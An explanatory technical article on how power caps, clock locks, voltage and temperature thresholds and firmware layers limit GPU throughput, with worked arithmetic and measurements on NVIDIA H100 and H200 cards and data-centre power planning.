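# Power caps, clock limits and BIOS modification as GPU throughput controls

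## What sets the speed of a GPU, and why would anyone limit it?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and GPUs now do much of the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. A GPU's throughput is the useful work it does per second. Depending on the job, people count that work in arithmetic operations, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or hashes (the trial calculations of cryptocurrency mining).

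A GPU's throughput depends partly on the chip's design and partly on adjustable limits on the board's power draw and the chip's clock speed, voltage and temperature. Firmware, the low-level software stored on or loaded into the card, enforces most of these limits. Overclockers, who run hardware faster than its maker specified, and cryptocurrency miners have spent years raising or evading them.

### Cores, clock and memory

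NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, builds its GPUs from repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM has its own arithmetic circuits and schedulers that send them instructions. Data sits in a large main memory beside the processor and reaches the SMs through a smaller, faster on-chip cache. The A100, a data-centre GPU, has 108 SMs, 40 MB of cache and a main memory that delivers up to 2,039 gigabytes per second, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*.

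A clock signal keeps the circuits in step. In each clock cycle an SM can complete a fixed number of operations, which gives the peak rate of the whole chip:

peak operations per second = number of units × operations per unit per cycle × clock frequency

The most common step in a neural network is the multiply-add, which by convention counts as two operations. An A100 SM completes 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers, or 2,048 operations. The chip has 108 SMs running at 1.41 billion cycles per second, which gives the 312 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA quotes. The newer H100 has 132 SMs running at 1.83 billion cycles per second for this kind of arithmetic, according to specifications compiled by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. Each SM does twice as much per cycle as an A100 SM, so the H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second.

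The clock is the easiest of the three factors to change after a chip leaves the factory, and the peak rate is proportional to it. An A100 at half its usual clock has a peak of 156 trillion operations per second. The clock also changes during ordinary use. San Diego State University (SDSU) lists 167 selectable speeds between 135 and 1,380 MHz for the V100, a GPU older than the A100. An automatic feature called GPU Boost picks the highest speed that the power, temperature and administrator's limits allow. A GPU is throttling when one of those limits forces its clock down.

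### Why speed costs power

The power that a chip draws has a static part and a dynamic part:

power = static power + dynamic power, where dynamic power ∝ voltage² × frequency

Static power comes mostly from current that leaks through the transistors whether or not they are computing. Dynamic power comes from switching. Each time a circuit changes state, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, which uses energy proportional to the square of the voltage. The clock frequency determines how often this happens, so dynamic power is proportional to the frequency times the square of the voltage. The constant of proportionality depends on the chip and on how many of its circuits are busy, which is why a GPU can draw very different amounts of power running two programs at the same clock.

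A higher clock also needs a higher voltage. Within one cycle, a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors and settle. A faster clock leaves less time for that, so the transistors have to switch faster, which requires a higher voltage. If the voltage is too low for the clock, the chip produces wrong results or crashes. GPU makers therefore store a voltage–frequency curve, a table that pairs each clock speed with a voltage.

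Because voltage rises with clock speed, power rises faster than speed. If a 10% higher clock needs 5% more voltage, dynamic power rises by 21% (1.10 × 1.05² ≈ 1.21). Power also falls faster than speed when the clock is lowered. Reducing the clock by 20% and the voltage by 10% cuts dynamic power by 35%.

Lowering the clock further eventually saves little power, because static power and most of the memory's power don't fall with the core clock. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) ran small language models on an H200, which is similar to the H100 but has faster memory. While the models were generating text, cutting the clock to a fifth reduced power by a factor of only about 1.5. Watts are therefore a poor proxy for operations per second, since the relationship between them varies with clock speed and from one program to another.

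### Work that follows the clock and work that does not

A GPU comes near its peak rate only if data arrives fast enough to keep the SMs busy. NVIDIA uses a simple model in which fetching and calculating overlap, so that the slower of the two sets the total time:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bytes per second)

Work is compute-bound if the first term is larger and memory-bound if the second is. An equivalent test compares the program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves, with the number of operations the chip could perform in the time its memory takes to deliver a byte. The V100 has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and its memory delivers 900 gigabytes per second, so it could perform 139 operations per byte. A program with a higher intensity than that is compute-bound.

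One of NVIDIA's examples is a single neural network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. It has about 4.2 million weights (the numbers learned in training), which take up 8.4 MB at two bytes each. To process one item, the GPU must fetch every weight and use it in one multiply-add, so it does about one operation per byte. On the figures above, the fetching takes roughly 9.3 microseconds and the arithmetic less than 0.1. If the GPU processes 512 items together, it fetches the weights once and uses them 512 times. The intensity rises to 315 operations per byte, and the arithmetic takes about 34 microseconds, while the memory transfers take 15.

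Halving the SM clock without changing the memory clock doubles the time for the batch of 512. The single item still takes 9.3 microseconds, because the SMs were already idle for nearly all of that time.

NVIDIA notes that the model is only a first approximation. Real programs often read the same data more than once, which lowers their intensity. A job too small to occupy all the SMs is limited by latency, the delay in starting and finishing each step, rather than by arithmetic or memory.

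A typical chatbot exchange contains both kinds of work. Suppose a user pastes in a long document and asks a question about it. The model first reads the whole prompt, processing all the tokens in parallel, much like the batch of 512. This phase, called prefill, is typically compute-bound. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the GPU has to fetch the weights again for each new token. This phase, called decode, is memory-bound when the GPU serves a single user. Ma and colleagues calculate that the dividing line on the H200 is about 206 operations per byte, while the main calculations of single-user decode do about one useful operation per byte. An operator can raise that number by answering many users at once, so that they share each fetch of the weights. But decode still takes up most of the running time of a typical language model service, so a limit that acts on the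 clock may have the least effect in the phase where the GPU spends most of its time.

### Where a limit can sit

Five layers of a GPU system can hold a limit. They differ mainly in who can change them.

| Layer | Where it sits | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses | In the silicon | The chipmaker, once, during manufacture |
| On-chip firmware | On small controllers inside the GPU | The chipmaker |
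| VBIOS | In a memory chip on the board | The chipmaker and the board maker; an owner with a flashing tool, if the card accepts the new image |
| Driver | In the host computer's operating system | The chipmaker writes it; the machine's administrator chooses which version to install |
| Administrator's tools | Commands on the host computer | Anyone with administrator rights, within a stored range |

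Fuses are microscopic links that a manufacturer can burn to record a value permanently. Chipmakers commonly use them to disable parts of a finished chip. The full H100 design has 144 SMs, but the product on sale has 132, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. Disabling SMs lowers the first factor in the peak-rate formula, and no clock setting can re-enable them. Fuses can also record which firmware versions a chip may run. NVIDIA states that it burns one family of these firmware-version fuses, in a product for cars, on its own production line and that software cannot program them.

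The next layer up is code that runs inside the GPU. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes several small controllers in NVIDIA's chips that handle start-up, security and power management. On many recent GPUs, one of them, the GPU System Processor, also performs management tasks that the driver used to handle on the host computer. Its firmware comes with the driver as ordinary files, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, so the machine's owner has them on disk and could edit them.

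Editing them achieves little, because the chip runs the firmware only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature from the vendor. On the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and its successor, Blackwell, a separate security processor begins the check. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, also in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the sequence. The security processor starts from code in read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. It verifies the signature on a first piece of firmware and starts it, and that firmware then verifies and loads the code for the GPU System Processor.

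The VBIOS is a firmware image in a flash memory chip on the graphics card. The on-chip controllers read their initial settings from it before the driver loads (Linux kernel documentation, *VBIOS*). It also holds the numbers that describe a particular board. NVIDIA's *BIOS Information Table* lists its contents, including tables for power policy, voltage and frequency, thermal policy, fans and overclocking.

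For example, a VBIOS for an Asus version of the RTX 3070, a gaming card, sets a power target of 240 W and a maximum of 270 W, with a rated temperature of 83 °C and a maximum of 90 °C, according to TechPowerUp's *Asus RTX 3070 8 GB BIOS*. These tables also govern parts outside the processor, such as the voltage regulator, which is a separate component on the board. Envytools' *nVidia GPU introduction*, a guide to mostly older cards, adds that some boards have a separate temperature monitor as well.

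Administrators control a GPU through its driver, which passes it instructions from the host computer. NVIDIA's standard tool for this, a command-line program called nvidia-smi, lets them set a power limit in watts, apply a clock lock (which fixes the core clock or confines it to a range) or choose a target temperature. According to NVIDIA's manual, all three need administrator rights, and the power limit has to fall between a minimum and a maximum that the card reports. Software settings therefore work only within the limits set by the VBIOS. The owner of the Asus card can choose 200 W or 260 W in software, but to get 300 W he has to change the VBIOS or find a way around it.

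### Why anyone would want a slower GPU

The oldest reason to limit a GPU is heat, which shortens the life of components and can make a chip fail outright. Makers have to set speeds that their worst chips can sustain. NVIDIA's *Virtual P-state Table*, a specification for older cards, defines the base clock as the fastest setting that worst-case silicon can sustain thermally in worst-case conditions. Most chips can therefore run faster, and overclockers use that margin. Data centres limit GPUs to stay within a power budget. Ma and colleagues explain that large operators install less power supply than their machines could draw if all ran at full speed together, and cap the rare peaks. Vendors also slow some products down so that they can sell faster ones at a higher price, or to comply with export law. *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*, from Tom's Hardware, reports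 that this card for the Chinese market has a rated AI performance 29% below the standard card's. Some proposals for governing AI would cap the rate at which hardware can run AI models.

### Chosen and imposed limits

In the first two cases the owner of the GPU usually wants the limit. The computing centre in Erlangen, Germany, where Ma and colleagues did part of their work, caps its H200s at 600 W, although the default limit is 700 W. An administrator there could undo this with one command, but the centre wants to keep the cap. A limit like this has to work reliably, but it does not have to withstand attempts by the owner to bypass it.

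An imposed limit is one the owner would remove if they could. A vendor may impose it to protect the price of another product, or a government may require it by law. It can use the same mechanism as a limit the owner chose, even the same table entry, but the two differ in who tries to defeat them.

Whether a limit is chosen or imposed can also depend on a person's control over the machine. In *Using NVML API on HPC cluster without root access*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a researcher had obtained promising results by varying a local GPU's clock to save energy. Repeating the experiment on an A100 in a shared cluster required administrator rights, which the researcher did not expect to get, so the researcher would have to accept the clock settings chosen by the cluster's owner.

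That limit held because the researcher had neither administrator rights nor physical access to the machine. An owner who wants to remove a limit has both, so he can install another driver, write a new image to the VBIOS chip, solder wires to the board, and replace the card if he ruins it. A power limit or clock lock set with nvidia-smi therefore cannot constrain him, and any limit imposed on him has to be in the VBIOS, the signed firmware or the silicon.

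## How does a power limit slow a GPU?

A power limit is the maximum power, in watts, that a graphics card may draw. The draw depends on the program and the data as well as the clock, so the firmware cannot set it directly and instead enforces the limit by changing the clock. It measures the power many times a second, lowers the clock and voltage if the reading is too high, and raises them again when the reading falls.

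### The control loop

The measurement usually relies on a shunt resistor, a component of tiny, known resistance that sits in the power line. The voltage across it is proportional to the current flowing through it. Peres (2013), in *Reverse engineering power management on NVIDIA GPUs*, gives the calculation:

power = supply voltage × (voltage across the resistor ÷ its resistance)

If a 0.005-ohm resistor on a 12-volt line has 0.1 volts across it, the current is 20 amperes and the line is delivering 240 W. Peres, who worked on an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA cards, also found that some older chips used a cheaper method, estimating their power from the activity of each block of circuits about 540,000 times a second.

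The firmware or a dedicated circuit then compares the reading with the limit. Peres illustrates this step with a limiter from the same older chips, which aims to keep the power between 110 and 120 W. It has a speed setting from 0 to 255, which determines how much of the time the chip runs at its full clock and how much at a slower one. After each reading the limiter adjusts the setting:

| Power reading | Change to the speed setting |
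|---|---|
| Above 130 W | −30 |
| 120 to 130 W | −10 |
| 110 to 120 W | None |
| 100 to 110 W | +5 |
| Below 100 W | +20 |

The further power draw rises above the limit, the more the GPU cuts its clock speed. Between the power levels that trigger cuts and those that trigger increases, a neutral band leaves the clock unchanged, which keeps it from swinging back and forth around a single target. The cuts are bigger than the increases, so the chip slows down faster than it speeds up.

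This limiter could not change the voltage quickly enough to keep up with its readings, so it changed only the clock, and dynamic power fell only in proportion to the clock. The controllers in current GPUs change both by choosing a lower point on the voltage–frequency curve, which saves more power for each megahertz lost but takes longer. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes firmware that acts roughly once a millisecond and reports that vendors have not disclosed how these controllers work.

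Power can jump much faster than that, for example when a program switches from light work to heavy arithmetic. Under an industry specification that Jain and colleagues cite, a module rated at 700 W may draw up to twice as much for no more than 20 microseconds. Separate circuits have to handle spikes too short for the firmware to catch. A power limit therefore applies to the average over some milliseconds, and the card can exceed it briefly without any fault.

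When the power draw falls, the control loop raises the clock. The first version of GPU Boost raised it until the card reached its power target, according to Herbst (2016) in *Power management update on Nouveau*. A heavily loaded card therefore stays near its limit while its clock varies with the demands of the program. A lightly loaded card may never reach the limit, in which case, as Ma and colleagues point out, the cap has no effect and the clock stays at its default.

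A GPU takes longer to respond to a big change in the limit itself. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) describes a system that moves power from one GPU in a server to another. In its tests, an AMD MI300X data-centre GPU took some time to reduce its power draw after a 47% cut in its limit, then kept to the new level. After lowering one GPU's limit, the system waits hundreds of milliseconds before raising the other's, so that the two together never exceed the server's supply.

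Much of this happens inside the GPU. Peres found that a small controller on NVIDIA's chips enforces the power budget, among other tasks, and notes that such a controller can keep managing power after the host computer crashes. nvidia-smi displays the status "SW Power Cap" while the loop is holding the clock down and counts the microseconds it has spent doing so. NVIDIA's manual also describes a hardware "power brake", which lets an outside device, such as the server's power supply, cut the core clock to half or less.

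The control loop acts on the power reading even when it is wrong. *RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a 600 W workstation card that reported drawing about 1,200 W while idle. The card ran at 510 MHz, with about a sixth of its normal performance. The false power reading is a more likely cause than the temperature thresholds of −5, −2 and 0 °C that the user blamed. NVIDIA's manual explains that some cards list these thresholds as margins relative to the maximum operating temperature. A power reading that is too low would let a card exceed its limit without slowing down, and some overclockers have altered the current sensors to produce this error deliberately.

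### Default, minimum and maximum

The VBIOS stores the default power limit that applies when the card starts, as well as the minimum and maximum that bound any software setting. The developers of the open-source driver had to work out for themselves how the VBIOS stores these values. Herbst (2016), in *Expose power budget cap via hwmon*, reported that the cap could be read from a "power budget table" on two generations of NVIDIA cards from the 2010s. The code in *nvbios/power_budget*, from the same set of changes, reads minimum, average and maximum wattages from each entry in the table, and a header field identifies the entry that holds the cap.

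Even when an administrator sets a limit within the stored range, the card may enforce a lower one. NVIDIA's manual distinguishes the limit that software requests from the enforced limit, which is the lowest of all the limits in force. Recent data-centre products also have a limit for the whole module, which can include a CPU and other components as well as the GPU. The GPU may therefore have to slow down while still below its own limit.

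The setting is lost when the machine reboots or the driver unloads, according to NVIDIA's *Device Commands*. On Linux the driver can unload whenever no program is using the GPU, unless the administrator has turned on "persistence mode", which keeps the driver loaded but also resets at every reboot. A computing centre that wants a lasting cap has to reapply it with a start-up script. Anyone who controls the machine can delete the script and restart, which returns the card to the default limit in its VBIOS.

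### How much clock a watt buys

A simple idealisation gives a first estimate of what a power limit costs. If the voltage could fall in exact proportion to the frequency, the rule for dynamic power (voltage² × frequency) would become

dynamic power ∝ frequency³

To cut dynamic power by 30%, the GPU would have to lower its clock by about 11%, because the cube root of 0.70 is about 0.89. Halving the dynamic power would require a 21% lower clock. Raising the clock by 10% would take 33% more dynamic power, which is why the last few hundred megahertz use so much power.

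Clock speeds on real cards fall more than this. One reason is that the limit applies to the whole board, while the loop can reduce only part of the board's power. Suppose a card draws 700 W: 500 W of dynamic power in the cores and 200 W for static power and memory. If the limit is set 30% lower, at 490 W, and the 200 W stays roughly constant, the cores have to drop from 500 W to 290 W. That 42% cut lowers the clock by 17% instead of 11%.

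The voltage also falls more slowly than the clock. In an earlier example, a 20% lower clock allowed a 10% lower voltage and cut dynamic power by 35%, whereas the cube law would give 49%. The transistors also need a minimum voltage to work. Once the card reaches it, lowering the clock further reduces dynamic power only in proportion to the clock.

Programs that are partly or wholly memory-bound slow down by less than the clock does. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, lowered the limit on the GPUs in one of its clusters from 400 W to 225 W and kept 90% of their performance. If all 400 W had been dynamic power, the cube law would predict a 17% lower clock, and the true drop at full load was probably greater. Performance fell by only 10% presumably because some jobs did not need the full clock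 or did not reach the power limit.

### The H100 and H200 under a cap

*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026), from the computing centre in Erlangen, reports the most detailed recent measurements. It compares the H100 and H200, which have the same peak arithmetic rate and default limit of 700 W, although the H200's memory delivers about twice as much data per second. The team set caps from 200 to 700 W in steps of 100 W. At each cap, they ran two small test programs 50 times on each of 16 GPUs of each type, giving 800 measurements per combination of program, cap and GPU type. One program multiplied large matrices and was compute-bound. The other read and wrote 80 GB of data with very little arithmetic and was memory-bound.

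In matrix multiplication, both GPUs used all the power the cap allowed. Raising the cap from 200 to 400 W made them much faster, but above 500 W each further 100 W added only about 10% to their speed. Applying the cube law to the whole board's power would give smaller gains of 6% from 500 to 600 W and 5% from 600 to 700 W. This difference would be expected if a substantial part of the board's power is fixed, because each extra 100 W would then raise the cores' power by a larger percentage.

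In this program, the H100 was slightly faster than the H200 at the same power cap. The cap alone caused the difference, because the H200's faster memory draws more power and leaves less for the SMs, which then have to run at a lower clock.

With the memory-bound program, by contrast, the H100 drew only about 350 W at full memory bandwidth, and it kept that bandwidth even under a cap of 200 W, less than a third of the default limit. The loop lowered the SM clock, but the program did not slow down because the memory clock stayed the same at every cap and the slower SMs could still request data as fast as the memory could deliver it.

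The H200 needed at least 550 W for its full bandwidth and lost some of it at caps of 300 W and below. Under a 200 W cap, it still drew about 250 W, even though its SM clock fell to 345 MHz, the lowest it supports. Its memory alone can draw around 220 W in this program, and the loop did not slow the memory, so the firmware had nothing else to reduce once the SM clock reached its minimum. The same GPU stayed within 200 W when multiplying matrices, which put less load on the memory. The card can therefore accept a power limit and still exceed it by a quarter for as long as the program runs.

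The team also trained a vision transformer, a neural network that processes images, on one GPU of each type. This workload is closer to ordinary AI work and lies between the two extremes. The two GPUs were about equally fast at 400 W. The H200 was faster at higher power, and the H100 was faster at lower power. At 200 W, the H200 slowed sharply as its clock approached the minimum.

Other chips have different thresholds. In *GROMACS Unplugged*, Afzal, Kahler and colleagues (2025) capped the power of four older or smaller NVIDIA GPUs running simulations of moving molecules. Performance stayed level as they lowered the cap, until the cap reached a threshold that depended on the chip and the simulation. The A100 kept nearly all of its performance when capped well below its usual power.

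Power caps can also reduce memory bandwidth, even when they seem high. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) measured the GB200, a newer NVIDIA product with a limit of up to 1,200 W per GPU. Its bandwidth was constant down to 1,000 W but 15% lower at 800 W. The cap made little difference to the speed of matrix multiplications with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte, because these rarely use the chip's full arithmetic capacity.

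### Different speeds from the same model

Two GPUs of the same model under the same cap can run at different speeds. Small manufacturing differences between chips change how fast their transistors can switch and how much current they leak, as *ClusterBench* (2026) explains. A chip that leaks more current uses more of its power allowance on static power, so it reaches the limit at a lower clock. Manufacturers also adjust the voltage to the individual chip. Herbst's slides on NVIDIA cards of the 2010s give formulas for the voltage based on temperature and a calibration factor for each chip, so two cards of the same model can need different voltages at the same clock.

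Differences in cooling add to the spread in speed between GPUs. Leakage rises with temperature, and a GPU in a warm part of a server may also reach its temperature limit. *GEM* (2026) reports that GPUs in the same server run at different clocks on the same work, and that the gap widens as the load brings them closer to their temperature limits. But *PAL* (2024) reports that temperature explains only part of the difference, and that slow GPUs stay slow from day to day.

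*PRISM* (2025) found that A100s multiplying matrices in production clusters differed by up to 500 MHz in clock speed and 140 W in power. The spread in clock speed is more than a third of the A100's 1,410 MHz maximum. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that compute-intensive programs vary the most because they trigger the power controls. It also reports that, on five clusters, users who asked for four GPUs received at least one slow one between 22% and 50% of the time.

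In Erlangen, one of the 16 H200s consistently used about 10% more memory power than the others. Repeated measurements on any single GPU varied by less than 5%, so most of the scatter in the results came from differences between chips.

The data that a program processes also affects its power draw, because random data makes the circuits switch more often than repetitive data does. Ujeniya and colleagues found differences of up to 100 W between random and constant data, so they filled their arrays with random numbers. Under a cap, a program that works on repetitive data could use the spare power to run at a higher clock.

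This variation is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to control speed. A regulator or vendor could measure how fast a typical card runs at a 400 W limit, but other cards of the same model would be faster or slower, and the owner could gain some speed by choosing efficient chips and cooling them well.

### Why data centres cap their own GPUs

Variation between individual cards matters less to data-centre operators, who mostly care about the total power and output of thousands of GPUs. Some cap their GPUs to save energy and reduce heat. The supercomputing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) capped its V100s at 60% of their maximum power. Zhao and colleagues compared 19,676 capped jobs with about 100,000 uncapped ones. GPUs running capped jobs drew less power and stayed cooler, with little apparent effect on performance.

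The small effect on performance is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the jobs would rarely have reached the cap. A 60% cap on a V100 is about 150 W, and three-quarters of the jobs in the data averaged less than 95 W. The centre also did not assign jobs to capped GPUs at random, although the researchers tried to correct for this statistically. They also warn that users who notice a slowdown may request more GPUs and cancel out the savings.

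If the electricity grid is short of power and its operator asks large customers to reduce demand, a data centre can also lower its GPUs' power limits for a few hours. Its jobs keep running, but more slowly.

The strongest motive at present is to fit more GPUs into a fixed supply. Ardestani and colleagues describe how Meta, the owner of Facebook, planned a data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs and a supply of 150 MW. Meta considers electricity a tighter constraint than the supply of chips, and it wanted the most computation from the whole site. In simplified form, its calculation was:

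total throughput = number of GPUs × throughput of each GPU at the chosen limit

number of GPUs = total power ÷ (power limit + other power needed per GPU)

The supply works out at about 1,800 W per GPU. Suppose 600 W of that goes to each GPU's share of the network, the CPUs and other equipment, and the GPU itself has a limit of 1,200 W. Lowering the limit by 20%, to 960 W, reduces the total to 1,560 W per GPU, so the same supply can run 15% more GPUs. With those GPUs added, the site's total throughput rises as long as each GPU loses less than 13% of its throughput.

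According to Meta's figures, the best power limit for large training jobs was 80% of the maximum. A lower limit would have made room for more GPUs, but each would have lost too much speed while still needing its full share of the other equipment. Operators have to choose the limit 6 to 12 months before a new GPU is generally available, using the vendor's projections, and then refine it once they can measure the real hardware.

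Meta keeps adjusting the limits while the data centre is running. The GPUs in a large training job regularly wait for one another, so one slow GPU delays the rest. If Meta let each GPU or rack manage its power separately, a few would slow down and delay the others. Ardestani and colleagues explain that when a power panel or switchboard nears its capacity, Meta therefore lowers the limit on every GPU connected to it.

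## How do clock, voltage and temperature limits work?

A power limit lets the clock vary, so the same setting can give different speeds on different cards and programs. An administrator who wants a particular speed can lock the clock instead. Voltage and temperature limits affect speed only indirectly, because the firmware lowers the clock to keep the chip within them.

### The tables behind the clock

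According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the company's cards have performance states from P0 (the fastest) to P12 (the slowest). Broadly, the state determines the memory clock and the range of available core clocks. An idle card drops to a slow state to save power, and a card running a heavy program normally stays in P0. Within a state, the firmware picks a core clock from a list of supported frequencies and finds the matching voltage on the voltage–frequency curve.

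Suppose a card's curve pairs 1,500 MHz with 0.80 volts, 1,800 MHz with 0.95 volts and 1,980 MHz with 1.05 volts. (These voltages are invented.) If the maker caps the voltage at 1.05 volts to protect the transistors, the card cannot run faster than 1,980 MHz. A limit of 0.95 volts would hold it to 1,800 MHz. The voltage limit therefore acts as a clock limit as long as the curve stays the same. nvidia-smi can display voltage readings but has no option for setting the voltage, so an administrator using it can lower the voltage only by lowering the clock.

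Specifications usually give a base clock, which even the worst chips can sustain, and a higher boost clock, which the card can reach when power and temperature allow. For the H100 PCIe, a plug-in card version of the H100 with a 350 W limit, TechPowerUp lists a base clock of 1,095 MHz and a boost clock of 1,755 MHz. Vendors calculate peak speed from the boost clock, which in this case gives a figure 60% higher than the base clock would. NVIDIA uses "peak clock" and "boost clock" to mean the same thing for its data-centre GPUs, according to a footnote in its H100 white paper. nvidia-smi also reports a maximum clock, the highest frequency at which the maker designed each part of the chip to run.

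The boost clock can also depend on which circuits are busy. Most AI arithmetic takes place in tensor cores, circuits inside each SM that multiply small blocks of numbers. In *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user could not reproduce the 756 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA quotes for the H100 PCIe. The card has 114 SMs that each complete 4,096 operations per cycle, or about 819 trillion per second at 1,755 MHz. The user later found that a table in NVIDIA's white paper gives a lower boost clock for tensor cores, 1,620 MHz, which explains the difference.

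### Locks and offsets

To lock the core clock, an administrator gives nvidia-smi a minimum and a maximum frequency, or a single value. The GPU uses the closest frequencies it supports. The command works on GPUs from the V100's generation onward. Its default mode holds the frequency as accurately as the hardware can. A second mode uses feedback controllers to get more work per watt from some programs, but the clock may settle slightly away from the requested value.

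The clock can't go above the upper end of the range, but it can fall below the lower end. For example, a card locked between 1,500 and 1,980 MHz can still drop below 1,500 MHz if it becomes too hot or draws too much power. According to a reply in *How to force/lock SM and Memory clocks on RTX 5090 (Headless Linux)*, another thread on the developer forum, no clock setting on an NVIDIA GPU can override the chip's built-in protections. The same reply warns that owners have less control over the clock on gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 than on data-centre cards.

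People lock GPU clocks to make software performance measurements repeatable. NVIDIA advises developers to lock the core and memory clocks, take their measurements and then reset both, preferably with a script. Unlocked clocks can vary even when nothing obvious has changed. Ma and colleagues found that their H200 usually ran at about 1,830 MHz while a model was generating text, but it ran at 1,590 MHz in 2 of 15 combinations of model and power cap. The caps did not cause the difference, since the GPU was drawing far less power than any of them allowed. The team attributed it to run-to-run variation in the clock set by the firmware.

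Clock locks also save energy. Gray (2024), in *Energy and Power Efficiency for Applications on the Latest NVIDIA Technology*, reports that an H100 simulating molecules used 197 kilojoules at 1,980 MHz and 134 at 1,200 MHz, a saving of 32%. Across seven programs, the GPU's best saving averaged 27%. But the programs ran more slowly, so the rest of the server and the cooling system stayed on for longer. When Gray included 276 W per GPU for this other equipment, the average saving fell to 8%, and with 558 W it was under 4%.

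Overclockers mostly use a different setting, the offset, which moves the whole voltage–frequency curve instead of choosing a point on it as a lock does. On the illustrative card, an offset of +100 MHz would pair 0.95 volts with 1,900 MHz instead of 1,800. The same maximum voltage would allow 2,080 MHz, if the chip could run that fast without errors. The owner could also keep the clock at 1,800 MHz and let the voltage fall, which is a form of undervolting. A limit on voltage alone therefore limits speed only weakly, because anyone who can apply a positive offset can get a higher clock from the same voltage.

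nvidia-smi now has an offset of its own, but only a negative one. On the Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, and on later GPUs, an administrator can shift the curve down by a number of megahertz within a range specific to the GPU. The GPU then runs more slowly at each voltage. NVIDIA describes the purpose as "deterministic performance tuning", and the command does not accept positive values.

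### The arithmetic of a 780 MHz lock

The effect of a clock lock on an H200's peak speed can be calculated from the formula for peak operations per second. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. That figure includes a doubling for sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications when half of a model's weights are zeros in a regular pattern. The GPU does not do twice as much arithmetic in that case, as Lockwood explains in *peak FLOPS*. The dense rate, without the doubling, is about 989 trillion.

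The H200 uses the same processor design as the H100, with 132 SMs. NVIDIA's white paper gives each SM four tensor cores, which makes 528 in all. Each tensor core completes 1,024 operations per cycle:

528 tensor cores × 1,024 operations per cycle = 540,672 operations per cycle

989 trillion operations per second ÷ 540,672 ≈ 1,830 million cycles per second

NVIDIA's rated speed therefore corresponds to a clock of about 1,830 MHz. Each megahertz is worth about 0.54 trillion operations per second, and a lock at 780 MHz lowers the peak to about 422 trillion, or 43% of the rated figure. The same calculation gives the peak at other clocks:

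| Core clock | Peak for 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | Peak for 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,980 MHz | 1,071 | 2,141 |
| 1,830 MHz | 989 | 1,979 |
| 1,590 MHz | 860 | 1,719 |
| 780 MHz | 422 | 843 |
| 345 MHz | 187 | 373 |

The H200 probably can't reach the top row's peak in practice. Its maximum clock is 1,980 MHz, but when Ma and colleagues left the clock unlocked, only light calculations ran near that speed. Matrix calculations ran at about 1,830 MHz during decode. During prefill, under their computing centre's 600 W limit, they ran at 1,500 to 1,600 MHz, which corresponds to a peak of 811 to 865 trillion. Locking the clock at 1,590 MHz would have changed the speed of those prefill calculations little, because the power limit was already holding them to about that speed. The bottom row shows the slowest clock the H200 supports, so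 a lock can lower the peak by at most about 81%.

At 780 MHz, by contrast, the lock limits the throughput of every program, because the chip has a fixed number of tensor cores and each completes a fixed number of operations per cycle. Repetitive data, an efficient chip or a better cooler would let a power-limited card run faster, but they cannot raise a locked clock. Two H200s therefore have the same peak throughput under the same lock, though they may not under the same power cap. The lock does not fix power draw, so an operator with a limited electricity supply still needs a power cap. Both settings can be in force together, and whichever requires the lower clock at a given moment determines the speed.

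The ceiling applies to operations in a particular number format. The H200 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A model that uses 8-bit numbers would therefore have a peak of 843 trillion operations per second at 780 MHz, which is close to the unlocked card's peak for 16-bit numbers. Anyone using a clock lock to cap arithmetic would have to specify the format or choose the clock based on the fastest format.

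A core clock lock also leaves the memory at full speed, so it has much less effect on memory-bound work such as single-user decode. The memory clock has a separate lock. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, a new memory clock takes effect only when the GPU next starts up, so the administrator has to reload the driver.

### Temperature thresholds

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs respond to heat in stages. Above the maximum operating temperature, software lowers the clock gradually. At a higher threshold, the hardware cuts the core clock by at least half, and at a higher one still, the GPU shuts down. Some cards also have a target temperature to maintain under load, which an administrator can set within a supported range.

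On the H100 PCIe the stages lie only a few degrees apart. NVIDIA's product brief gives the thresholds as margins, in degrees, from the point at which the software begins to slow the card:

- At 0 °C the card is at its maximum operating temperature.
- At −2 °C the hardware cuts the clock by 50%.
- At −5 °C the card shuts down.

A card at its boost clock of 1,755 MHz would fall to about 880 MHz at the second threshold. The first stage normally keeps the temperature from rising further, so a card that reaches the second probably has a cooling fault, such as a blocked fan or a failed pump.

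The memory has a temperature limit too. The H100 PCIe's reported margin covers the processor and its memory, and the software slows the card if either gets too hot. The hardware slowdown and shutdown depend on the GPU's own maximum temperature, so the reported margin can fall below −2 or −5 °C without triggering them, according to NVIDIA's manual.

These thresholds protect the hardware well, but a thermal limit would be a poor way to control speed. A chip's temperature depends on its surroundings and its cooler as well as its power. Once it has settled, roughly:

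chip temperature = temperature of the cooling air or liquid + power × thermal resistance

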